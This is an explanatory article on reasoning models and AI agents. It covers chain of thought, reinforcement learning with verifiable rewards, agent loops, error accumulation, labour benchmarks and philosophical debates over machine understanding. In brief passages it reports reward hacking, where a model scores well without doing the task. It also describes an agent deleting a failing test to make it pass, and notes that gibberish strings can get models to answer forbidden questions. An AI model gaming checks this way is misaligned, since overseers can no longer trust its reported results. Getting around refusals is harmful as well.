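# Emergent abilities, planning and understanding in reasoning models and AI agents

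## Reasoning models, agents, and what people mean by understanding

A reasoning model is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that writes intermediate text before it answers. With software that lets it run code, look things up and check its results, it can work on a single task for hours or days. Such systems first reached the public in 2024, and by the end of 2026 they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Researchers still disagree about whether the systems plan what they do and whether they understand any of it.

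A mathematical achievement in November 2026 did not bring agreement about whether AI models understand. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

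Explaining the proof is another matter. Alpöge published a short outline of the argument, and experts in the field could make no sense of it. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person." A version in ordinary mathematical prose would take up about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge had first given a figure of more than 250,000, then admitted that this was a joke.)

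Researchers give opposite answers to questions such as whether Claude understood the proof. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe researchers who look at the same system and disagree about whether it is really intelligent or only matches patterns. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, leave open whether language models think at all, but argue that if they do, they probably think only by association. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as the same kind of error, and says current models have a working understanding of limited domains.

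### Models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numbers people adjust through training. Its basic task is to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words or fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizing program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given the words "To be or not to", a trained model assigns a high probability to "be". To produce a longer passage, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

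A base model is a model that has had only its first round of training, on up to trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. Millière and Buckner call it "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine" because it continues text plausibly but may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A reasoning model goes through another round of training, which gets it to write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before its answer. Despite the name, this text is not necessarily a record of how the model arrived at the answer.

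A model by itself only produces text. If the text contains a request to run a program, ordinary software called the scaffold runs it and returns the results to the model. The scaffold also keeps notes and determines when to continue. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, working through a task in repeated steps. Many agents also have access to a verifier, which is anything that checks an output mechanically, such as a suite of software tests or Lean's proof checker.

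Chains of thought began as a way of writing prompts. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that large models, with no further training, solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt included a few worked examples with the steps spelled out. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first widely used model trained to produce chains of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, and published the model and an account of its training so other developers could build on the method.

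By 2026 attention had moved to agents on long tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks these agents by their "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is so wide because only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR had timed real people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or longer, so most of the task lengths at the top of the scale are estimates.

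### What understanding can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. In *Machine understanding*, a review led from Princeton that draws on philosophy and cognitive science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) propose treating understanding as a relation between a system and a target. On this view, "Does AI understand?" has no answer until someone specifies both. In the Riemann case, the target might be the whole proof, number theory, or the rules of Lean. The system could be Claude alone, Claude with its tools, or Claude and Alpöge together. The last option deserves serious consideration because the result seems to have required the expertise of Alpöge, who guided the model, as Quanta Magazine noted.

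That leaves the relation itself, and here Chen and colleagues distinguish two main accounts. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance. A system understands falling objects if it does well on a suitable range of tests about falling objects, and nothing more needs to be true of its insides. On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right thing inside, for instance a representation of the law that connects time and distance. ("Model" here means an inner model of the subject, which a language model may or may not contain.)

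An imaginary pair of programs brings the accounts into conflict. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time in seconds and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance and the measurements do not. Someone who equates understanding with the test score has to conclude that the table understands falling better than the formula does. Someone who holds a model-based account will favour EQUATION, which contains the dependence of distance on time that the table at best implies.

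With a different test, the ability-based account can lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and the question is about 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP returns nothing, while EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres.

People can be in LOOK-UP's position too. A student who memorises the answers to ten years of past papers may pass an exam that reuses the questions. The student understands the subject if the exam is the measure of ability, but not on a model-based account, because they have learned a list of answers and nothing that connects them. A defender of the ability-based account can fairly reply that the exam was bad, and that the student would have failed a few unfamiliar questions. But unfamiliar questions are hard to find for language models, because their training text is so vast that it often turns out to contain the test questions or close variants of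 them.

A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence that a person understands the law, because people who earn one have usually also acquired legal knowledge, experience and general skill. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored in the top tenth on the same exam, but Chen and colleagues point out that its score reflects no experience of legal work and may not reflect general skill either. A high mark may therefore not be good evidence of understanding in a machine.

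An AI system can answer even new questions correctly while its inner model is faulty. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan, and the routes it gave were accurate 99% of the time, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its predictions, the map included impossible streets. The model therefore did very well on an ability-based account, at least on the tested routes, but fell short on a model-based account because its map of the city was wrong.

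Model-based accounts also have problems. Nobody has settled which internal properties matter, and the methods for detecting them inside a network are often indirect. A system might also contain a representation that it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it, and most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands gravity. Hybrid accounts therefore require both the right inner model and behaviour that draws on it. Some philosophers also require a causal history that ties the system's words to the things they refer to, or conscious experience. These further requirements are most plausible when the thing to be understood is another person, since understanding grief seems more likely to require some experience of grief than understanding a proof is to require any particular feeling.

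Outside philosophy, most people use a rougher test of whether someone understands something, which is whether they can explain it. Mathematicians apply this test to themselves. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Aaronson (2026) predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (a mocking use of a sceptics' name for language models) that mathematicians would be satisfied only once they could "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves". The mathematician David Holmes told Quanta Magazine that being able to answer further questions is also part of what authorship of a proof has traditionally meant.

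Asking for an explanation is a weaker test of language models than it looks, because a model can have absorbed the standard explanation along with the standard answer, just as the student can. The test also fails people who plainly have a skill, such as the many cyclists who cannot say how they stay upright. The philosopher James Woodward has a more demanding version, in which grasping something means being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" For example, if gravity were half as strong, the object would fall half as far in the same time. Anyone can work this out from the formula, but not from the table or a memorized paragraph about Newton.

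### Doing, planning and understanding

Arguments about these systems often treat three questions as one: whether a system can do a task, whether it plans, and whether it understands. Each question needs different evidence. To find out whether an agent can do a task, it is enough to inspect the result, which a verifier can often do. The Lean checks on the Riemann proof are an example. They establish that the code proves the theorem, as Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, but they do not explain the proof.

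Planning is a way of reaching a result by working out steps towards a goal and considering in advance where they would lead. Many tasks do not require it. A person can get out of many mazes without planning a route by keeping one hand on the wall, and a careful planner can still fail for lack of skill. Planning also does not imply understanding. A satellite navigation program compares possible routes before the car moves, but few people would say it understands much about why anyone travels.

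Researchers give different answers about problem solving, planning and reasoning when asked about each separately. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. When asked what current systems lacked, 32% listed problem solving, defined as solving specific problems in a familiar domain, while 58% listed planning and 59% listed reasoning. 29% agreed that the systems were intelligent. The researchers responded between November 2024 and January 2025, when o1 was a few months old, so the percentages are a poor guide to opinion now. The gap between problem solving and planning is more useful, because it means that many respondents thought the systems could solve familiar problems but lacked the ability to plan.

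Sceptics sometimes argue that because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, so it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the later rounds of training, and the objective used to train a system doesn't fully describe what the system learned to do. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they conclude that a system understood a task just because it completed it.

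There are three broad views on whether the models understand. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and other sceptics hold that the models recombine patterns from the text they learned without understanding it. People who follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett hold that a system can do something extremely well without grasping what it is doing or why it works, so competence does not prove comprehension. Others think that the models do understand, but differently from humans. Keller and Eisenmann consider it premature to dismiss this possibility.

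## How a reasoning model inside an agent program completes a task

People who hold these three views mostly agree about how the systems work. Much of an agent's success depends on how neural networks compute and how errors accumulate, and both can be explained without settling whether the agent understands the task.

### Why writing more text helps

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer computes new values from what the layer below computed for the current token and the tokens before it. The top layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model goes through the same number of steps for every token, whether the next token is obvious or depends on a long calculation.

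Each token a model writes adds sequential steps of computation, because the token joins the input and the next pass through the layers can build on it. A model with 100 layers that answers immediately can do at most 100 layers' worth of work in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, it can do about 100,000 layers' worth. A longer prompt gives each layer more to read but adds no steps, because each layer handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel.

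Some problems don't need the extra steps. A network can count how often a word appears on a page by examining every word at once and adding up the matches. Other problems have to be solved more or less in order. One example is tracking the orientation of a twelve-sided die as someone turns it 50 times according to a list. The die can sit in 60 orientations, and the result of each turn depends on its orientation before that turn.

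He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a mathematically equivalent puzzle. Models that wrote down the running result after every turn solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 turns. Models that had to answer without writing anything could follow about 8 turns with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. When the researchers let the successful models write out their steps but replaced those steps with filler just before the answer, accuracy fell from 100% to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Writing down only some of the running results didn't help, at least in these small models.

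Much larger models have the same trouble. When He and colleagues described the puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, it got 62% right for lists of four turns and 29% for lists of eight. Without its chain of thought, it never got more than 3% right.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed what a chain of thought can add in general and found that it depends on how the chain's length grows with the length of the input, n.

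| Tokens written before the answer | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Solve only problems that suit a circuit of fixed depth; it cannot follow the die through a list of any length |
| About log n | About 10 | At best slightly more; it still cannot tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | 1,000 | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time, such as the die with its 60 orientations |
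| About n² | 1,000,000 | Tell whether a route exists through the one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n |

The proof of the positive results shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that an ordinary machine can do whatever a transformer does with t tokens on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, so a short chain cannot replace an enormous computation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a similar positive result for electronic circuits, showing that T tokens are enough for any problem that a circuit of size T can solve.

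The theorems about what a transformer cannot do rest on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The theorems about what it can do assume a slightly unusual transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. He and colleagues ran into this problem with an easier version of their puzzle, which a transformer can in principle solve in a single pass. The models they trained without a chain of thought got only a quarter of the answers right on long lists.

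The argument does seem to matter for ordinary mathematics. He et al. took four open reasoning models, let them finish their chains of thought on school and competition problems, and then replaced the chains with filler. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. The largest model retained the most accuracy, solving a third of the problems in one standard collection with no chain at all. The chains could matter in this way even if they were unreadable or didn't truthfully describe how the model reached its answer, which is a separate dispute.

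### Training with answers that a program can check

A base model can produce intermediate text when asked, but much of it is unhelpful. Developers improve this text through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems and a way to check the answers, but no worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make text like that in the better attempts more likely.

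*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its R1 model. DeepSeek started with a base model and gave it little more than an instruction to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The model made 16 attempts at each question. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. Attempts also earned credit for putting the markers in the right places. The model made more than five million attempts during training.

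What counts is how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem. For each attempt the training program computes

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Researchers call A the advantage. In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

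If the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two correct attempts together have the same total effect on the model as the six wrong ones, but in the opposite direction.

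If only 1 of the 8 had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all 8 had been correct, or all 8 wrong, the formula would have divided zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to give the denominator a small minimum value. Every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. Some programs divide by 7 instead of 8 when they compute the standard deviation of 8 attempts, which changes the advantages in the example to +1.62 and −0.54.

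*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, introduced the formula to reduce the computing resources needed for training. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well the model will do. The training program compares each attempt with that prediction to tell whether it was better than expected. The newer formula compares each attempt with the group's average score instead, which takes almost no extra computation because the program has to score the attempts anyway.

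Once the program has the advantages, it slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the changes small, the training objective removes the incentive to change an attempt's probability by more than a set ratio in a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

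Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. Two pages of perfect reasoning get −0.58 per token if the last line is wrong, while a page of nonsense gets +1.73 per token if it happens to end in the right answer. Over millions of attempts, good steps should appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so these errors tend to cancel out. *DeepSeekMath* also reports results from scoring each step separately, but that requires a second model to judge the steps.

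During training, R1-Zero's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not favour length. This roughly fits the serial-computation argument, since attempts that took more steps on a hard problem would succeed more often and training would then favour them. Guo and colleagues report that the model also began to re-examine its steps and try alternatives. Researchers dispute whether such training creates new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had.

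The method depends heavily on the checker. Guo and colleagues chose not to use neural networks to score answers to the reasoning problems because, in large-scale training, the model learns to get high scores from them without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but nobody has a fixed rule for scoring the quality of an essay. For general requests, DeepSeek trained R1 with networks that imitate human preferences, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training risked reward hacking.

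R1 could not use tools when it was released. It had also had little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt took too long to check. Models like it needed both tool use and more of this training before they could work well as agents.

### The agent loop

On each turn of the loop, the scaffold builds a new prompt and runs the model again without needing a person to step in. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold the "harness".

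The loop goes back to ReAct (short for "reasoning" and "acting"), a method that a team from Princeton and Google introduced in 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting let a model reason but gave it no way to look anything up, so an early factual error could carry through the rest of its reasoning. ReAct had the model alternate between writing a thought and proposing an action, with the result of each action added to the text before the next thought.

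Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agents, write one turn of this loop as

P(thought, action | history) = P(thought | history) × P(action | history, thought)

where the history contains everything so far, including the results of earlier actions. As mathematics this is trivial, because any probability of two things together splits up in this way. The order is what matters. The model writes its thought before it commits to an action, so the action can draw on all the serial computation that went into the thought.

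A small repair job shows how the loop runs. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and one of its automated tests has started to fail. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The scaffold puts together a prompt with the request, some notes on the project and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model writes a sentence or two about where to start, and then a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the output to the context, the text the model receives as input. The output shows that delivery for an order of exactly £50 came to £4.99 when it should have been free.

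The scaffold runs the model again on the whole context. The model requests a search for the code that sets delivery charges, and the scaffold returns a file with the line `if total > 50`. This leaves out orders of exactly £50, so the model proposes changing `>` to `>=`, and the scaffold edits the file and runs the tests again. The original test passes, but another fails because the same line handles orders from abroad, which the shop delivers free only above £50.

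The model could not have found this by thinking longer, because nothing in the context mentioned orders from abroad. After reading the new output, it proposes a separate condition for those orders, and all the tests pass. The model then writes a short summary. Because the summary contains no tool request, the scaffold treats the task as finished.

The model's parameters don't change during the task, so whatever the agent has learned about the shop exists only in the context, which has a maximum length. On longer jobs, the scaffold therefore needs some form of memory. It may replace older parts of the context with a summary, or let the model write notes to a file that it can read again the next day. If the agent wrongly notes that orders from abroad never qualify for free delivery, every later session will start from that mistake. *Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists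 carrying past errors forward among the main obstacles to long-running agents.

A scaffold can also start sub-agents, which are additional runs of the model with their own contexts and narrower jobs. One sub-agent might search a hundred files for every mention of delivery charges and return a five-line list, which keeps the full files out of the main agent's context. Liu and colleagues describe teams in which one agent assigns the work, others do it and another criticises the results. But Dao and colleagues report that ambiguous messages between agents lead to misunderstandings, and that agents often plan badly together even when cooperation would be the best choice.

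Verifiers matter more than either of these additions for a job like the repair. The tests showed that the agent's first fix had broken something else, which the agent might never have noticed by rereading the same line. Tests can also lead to reward hacking, because the quickest way to stop a test from failing is to delete it. Developers can guard against this by locking the test files or by running a second set of tests that the agent cannot read.

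The model can also be trained on the loop itself. The training program lets the agent work through a whole task and scores the final state rather than a single answer, for example by whether the tests pass. Liu and colleagues cite Search-R1, a system trained by reinforcement learning to reason and search over several turns. The advantage formula stays the same, but the crude assignment of credit becomes a bigger problem when one final score applies to fifty actions.

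### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of success is about 50% for a task of 69 steps and about 37% for one of 100 steps (0.99^100). To have an even chance over 1,000 steps, it would need to get each step right about 99.93% of the time.

A perfect check after each step would let the agent retry any step that failed. If the agent gets up to three independent tries per step, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance of completing all 100 steps then rises to about 99.99%, even though the agent still has a 1% chance of failing each try.

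The difference becomes enormous over very long tasks. Without a checker, a writer with a one-in-a-million chance of error on each line would produce all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof correctly about once in 24 million attempts.

Real agents don't meet the assumptions in this calculation, and the least realistic is probably that the tries are independent. A model that misreads an instruction is likely to misread it again. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of steps, and half of those failures are on steps it gets wrong every time. Even with three tries per step and a perfect check, its chance of completing 100 steps is then only about 61%.

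When Guo and colleagues took R1-Zero's most common answer from 16 attempts at each competition problem instead of a single answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, accuracy would have risen to well over 95%. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated on certain problems, which it kept getting wrong.

Checks are rarely perfect either. If a check lets through one wrong result in ten, the 99.99% drops to about 90%, even if the tries are independent. The shop's tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If nobody had written a test for orders from abroad, the agent would have stopped after its first fix with every test passing.

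Using a second model as the checker brings back the limit on serial computation. As He and colleagues point out, a model that gives its verdict in a single pass can check a chain of thought only if each step follows from earlier ones by a short computation. If a step depends on a long calculation that isn't written out, the model would have to redo it, which it can't do in a single pass. A model that writes out its own reasoning can do more computation before giving a verdict, and a program such as Lean can run for as long as the check requires.

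Many actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone or retried the way a file edit can. A calculation about single steps also leaves out some kinds of failure. According to Dao and colleagues, agents can get stuck in unproductive loops, and asking the model to reflect on its mistakes does not guarantee a correct solution.

A wrong step often doesn't ruin the task, however, so the calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that it does. Programmers fix most of their mistakes when something later fails to work, and an agent that reads its own error messages can do the same. The 37% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent. The calculation is more useful for showing why a small improvement in reliability, or a decent test suite, can make a previously hopeless task of several hours possible.

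### How much real work agents can do

Programming and formal mathematics have unusually good verifiers. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on work that is much harder to check (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its projects come from the freelance market and include architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis as well as software.

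The index contains 240 projects from 23 fields. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or over 25 hours per project on average, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. An agent must complete each project from start to finish, and human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work on the same job. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

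Under this strict scoring, a building plan with one room missing fails just as an empty file does, so an agent can get much better at the work before its score rises. The projects are also self-contained, so the agent doesn't have to find out what the client wants, a part of freelancing that many people find difficult.

When the index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported that the new model scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

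The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, partly because models improved and partly because the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds for its mid-2026 tests. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

Better mechanical checking is unlikely to explain most of the rise. An agent can run a program to confirm that a video file plays or that the measurements on a floor plan add up, but no program can check whether a client would accept the animation, so the agent has to rely on the model's judgement for that. By November 2026, the results satisfied human evaluators on about two projects in five.

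## The view that the models recombine learned text without understanding it

Sceptics can accept all of these results because their arguments are about how the systems produce the work. The most famous argument starts from the premise that the machine's answers are perfect.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle examined programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could report that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story.

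Searle imagined doing the program's job in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He sits in a locked room with a set of rules, in English, for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass him stories and questions. He follows the rules, and the symbols he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. His argument runs:

1. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do.
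2. He understands no Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough to understand Chinese, he would understand it.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are. In his terms, the program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meaning). He accepted that a machine can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks thanks to its biology, and he allowed that other materials might have the same power.

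Many computer scientists gave what Searle called the systems reply. They said that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Someone might insist that a second system inside the man now understands it. Searle replied that this second system doesn't know that any of its symbols refers to hamburgers, and that the only reason to credit it with understanding is that its answers are good. But the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

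Searle is right about that last point, but his reply assumes that he would notice any understanding the memorized rules produced. That assumption is hard to be confident about at the scale of a language model. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one token. At one operation a second, Searle would need about 11,000 years per token, and nobody has reliable intuitions about what would go on in the head of a man who could do this.

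### Words without a world

Searle gave a similar answer to people who proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Some of the symbols reaching him would come from the camera, but he wouldn't know that, and they would mean no more to him than the rest.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed that symbols could get their meaning through the senses. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary entirely in Chinese. Every entry defines one unknown symbol using others, and looking those up only leads to more unknown symbols.

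1. A purely symbolic system connects its symbols only to other symbols.
2. Such connections give a symbol no meaning unless some of the symbols already have one.
3. Therefore any meaning in the system comes from the people who interpret it.

Harnad's solution was to connect a few basic symbols to the senses and build the others from them. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes by sight, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognize a zebra the first time they see one. He suggested using neural networks to learn what horses look like.

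*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed his argument only at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a similar problem for networks that learn from text alone, which have no more contact with horses than a dictionary has. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He suspects that regularities in language that appear only at enormous scale help it, but he still holds that its words lack a direct connection to the things they name.

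In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and then impersonates one of the islanders. It can make small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it can't give a useful answer.

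1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate.
2. A model that trains only on text receives only the words.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.

They conclude that such a model can't learn meaning, no matter how much text it gets.

The octopus in the story had only two people's messages to learn from. A model trained on thousands of accounts of bear attacks can give sensible advice about bears, so the story is a poor guide to what models can do. But the argument doesn't depend on the story, and critics have disputed its first and third premises.

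Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. People know what "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean, though nobody can point to either. Even a postage stamp could be a barcode, a sheet of glass or a pheromone that ants use for their mail. Something is a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery, and a model can learn such relations from text. Against the third premise, they compare text to the movements of the moon. People could work out a theory of gravity from those movements because gravity produced them, and a model might likewise work out human concepts from the text those concepts produced. They accept that the octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut and that its concept of one is poorer for that.

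Another reply concerns how words refer to things. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the suggestion that models trained on that community's writing inherit the name's reference in much the same way.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects Piantadosi and Hill's reply even for "and", the word that the reply fits best. "And" refers to nothing, and many philosophers think its meaning consists in the rules for reasoning with it. Yet the paper claims that the word is meaningless when a model produces it. If so, a model could follow all of those rules and still mean nothing by the word, and no test of how the model uses the word could show otherwise.

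Agents complicate the second premise. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it has learned something about deletion from the computer's response. But van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback mostly reaches the model as more text.

### Approximate retrieval

Unlike these arguments, Subbarao Kambhampati's hypothesis predicts which mistakes a model will make. He developed it by testing models on planning problems. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, but a language model rebuilds text word by word from learned patterns, so it mixes its sources and can't guarantee to reproduce any of them. Kambhampati thinks this mixing explains both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements.

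He compares the models to job candidates who have read a collection of interview questions and so can explain why manhole covers are round.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the idea to reasoning models. Because reinforcement learning typically rewards only the final answer, the intermediate text doesn't have to be valid reasoning, as long as it makes a correct answer more likely. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for an addition to the prompt such that

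P(correct answer | T + PA) > P(correct answer | T)

where T is the task and PA, for "prompt augmentation", is the text that the model adds. The addition may work by making the problem look more like those in the training data. It need not make sense to a reader. People have found strings of gibberish that get models to answer forbidden questions when added to a prompt. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that the process resembles mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

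Kambhampati and colleagues present this explanation as speculative. They argue much more firmly that users shouldn't treat the intermediate text as an account of how the model reached its answer, and they cite experiments in which models trained on irrelevant text still solved problems well. They exclude requests to tools from these claims, because a tool has to be able to interpret a request.

The hypothesis could also explain why reasoning models improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where software can identify many successful solutions for a model to imitate. But people also learn faster with reliable feedback, so this pattern is weak evidence for retrieval. The recent rise in Remote Labor Index scores is harder to explain this way, since software can't check most of the work in that index.

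The puzzle that He and colleagues used, which amounts to tracking a die through a list of turns, is a more direct problem for this view. No stored text contains the answer for a long random list, and their small transformers could find it only by writing down the result of each turn. In this case, at least, the intermediate text served as a calculation. Kambhampati and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that the text needn't have a meaning. But accepting it makes "retrieval" a less accurate name for what happens.

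The same question arises with original proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times," but he suspects that models combine familiar steps into something plausible, which a verifier can then check. Mathematicians also build proofs largely from familiar steps, but on his account reasoning requires the ability to establish from first principles that a hunch is correct. An external verifier can supply that ability, so a correct proof doesn't show that the model has it.

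### Jagged abilities and wishful names

Kambhampati accepts that the models are useful, and since at least 2024 he has recommended using them to generate ideas that a reliable verifier then checks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that AI reasoning "works," but added that much of the intermediate text can be removed.

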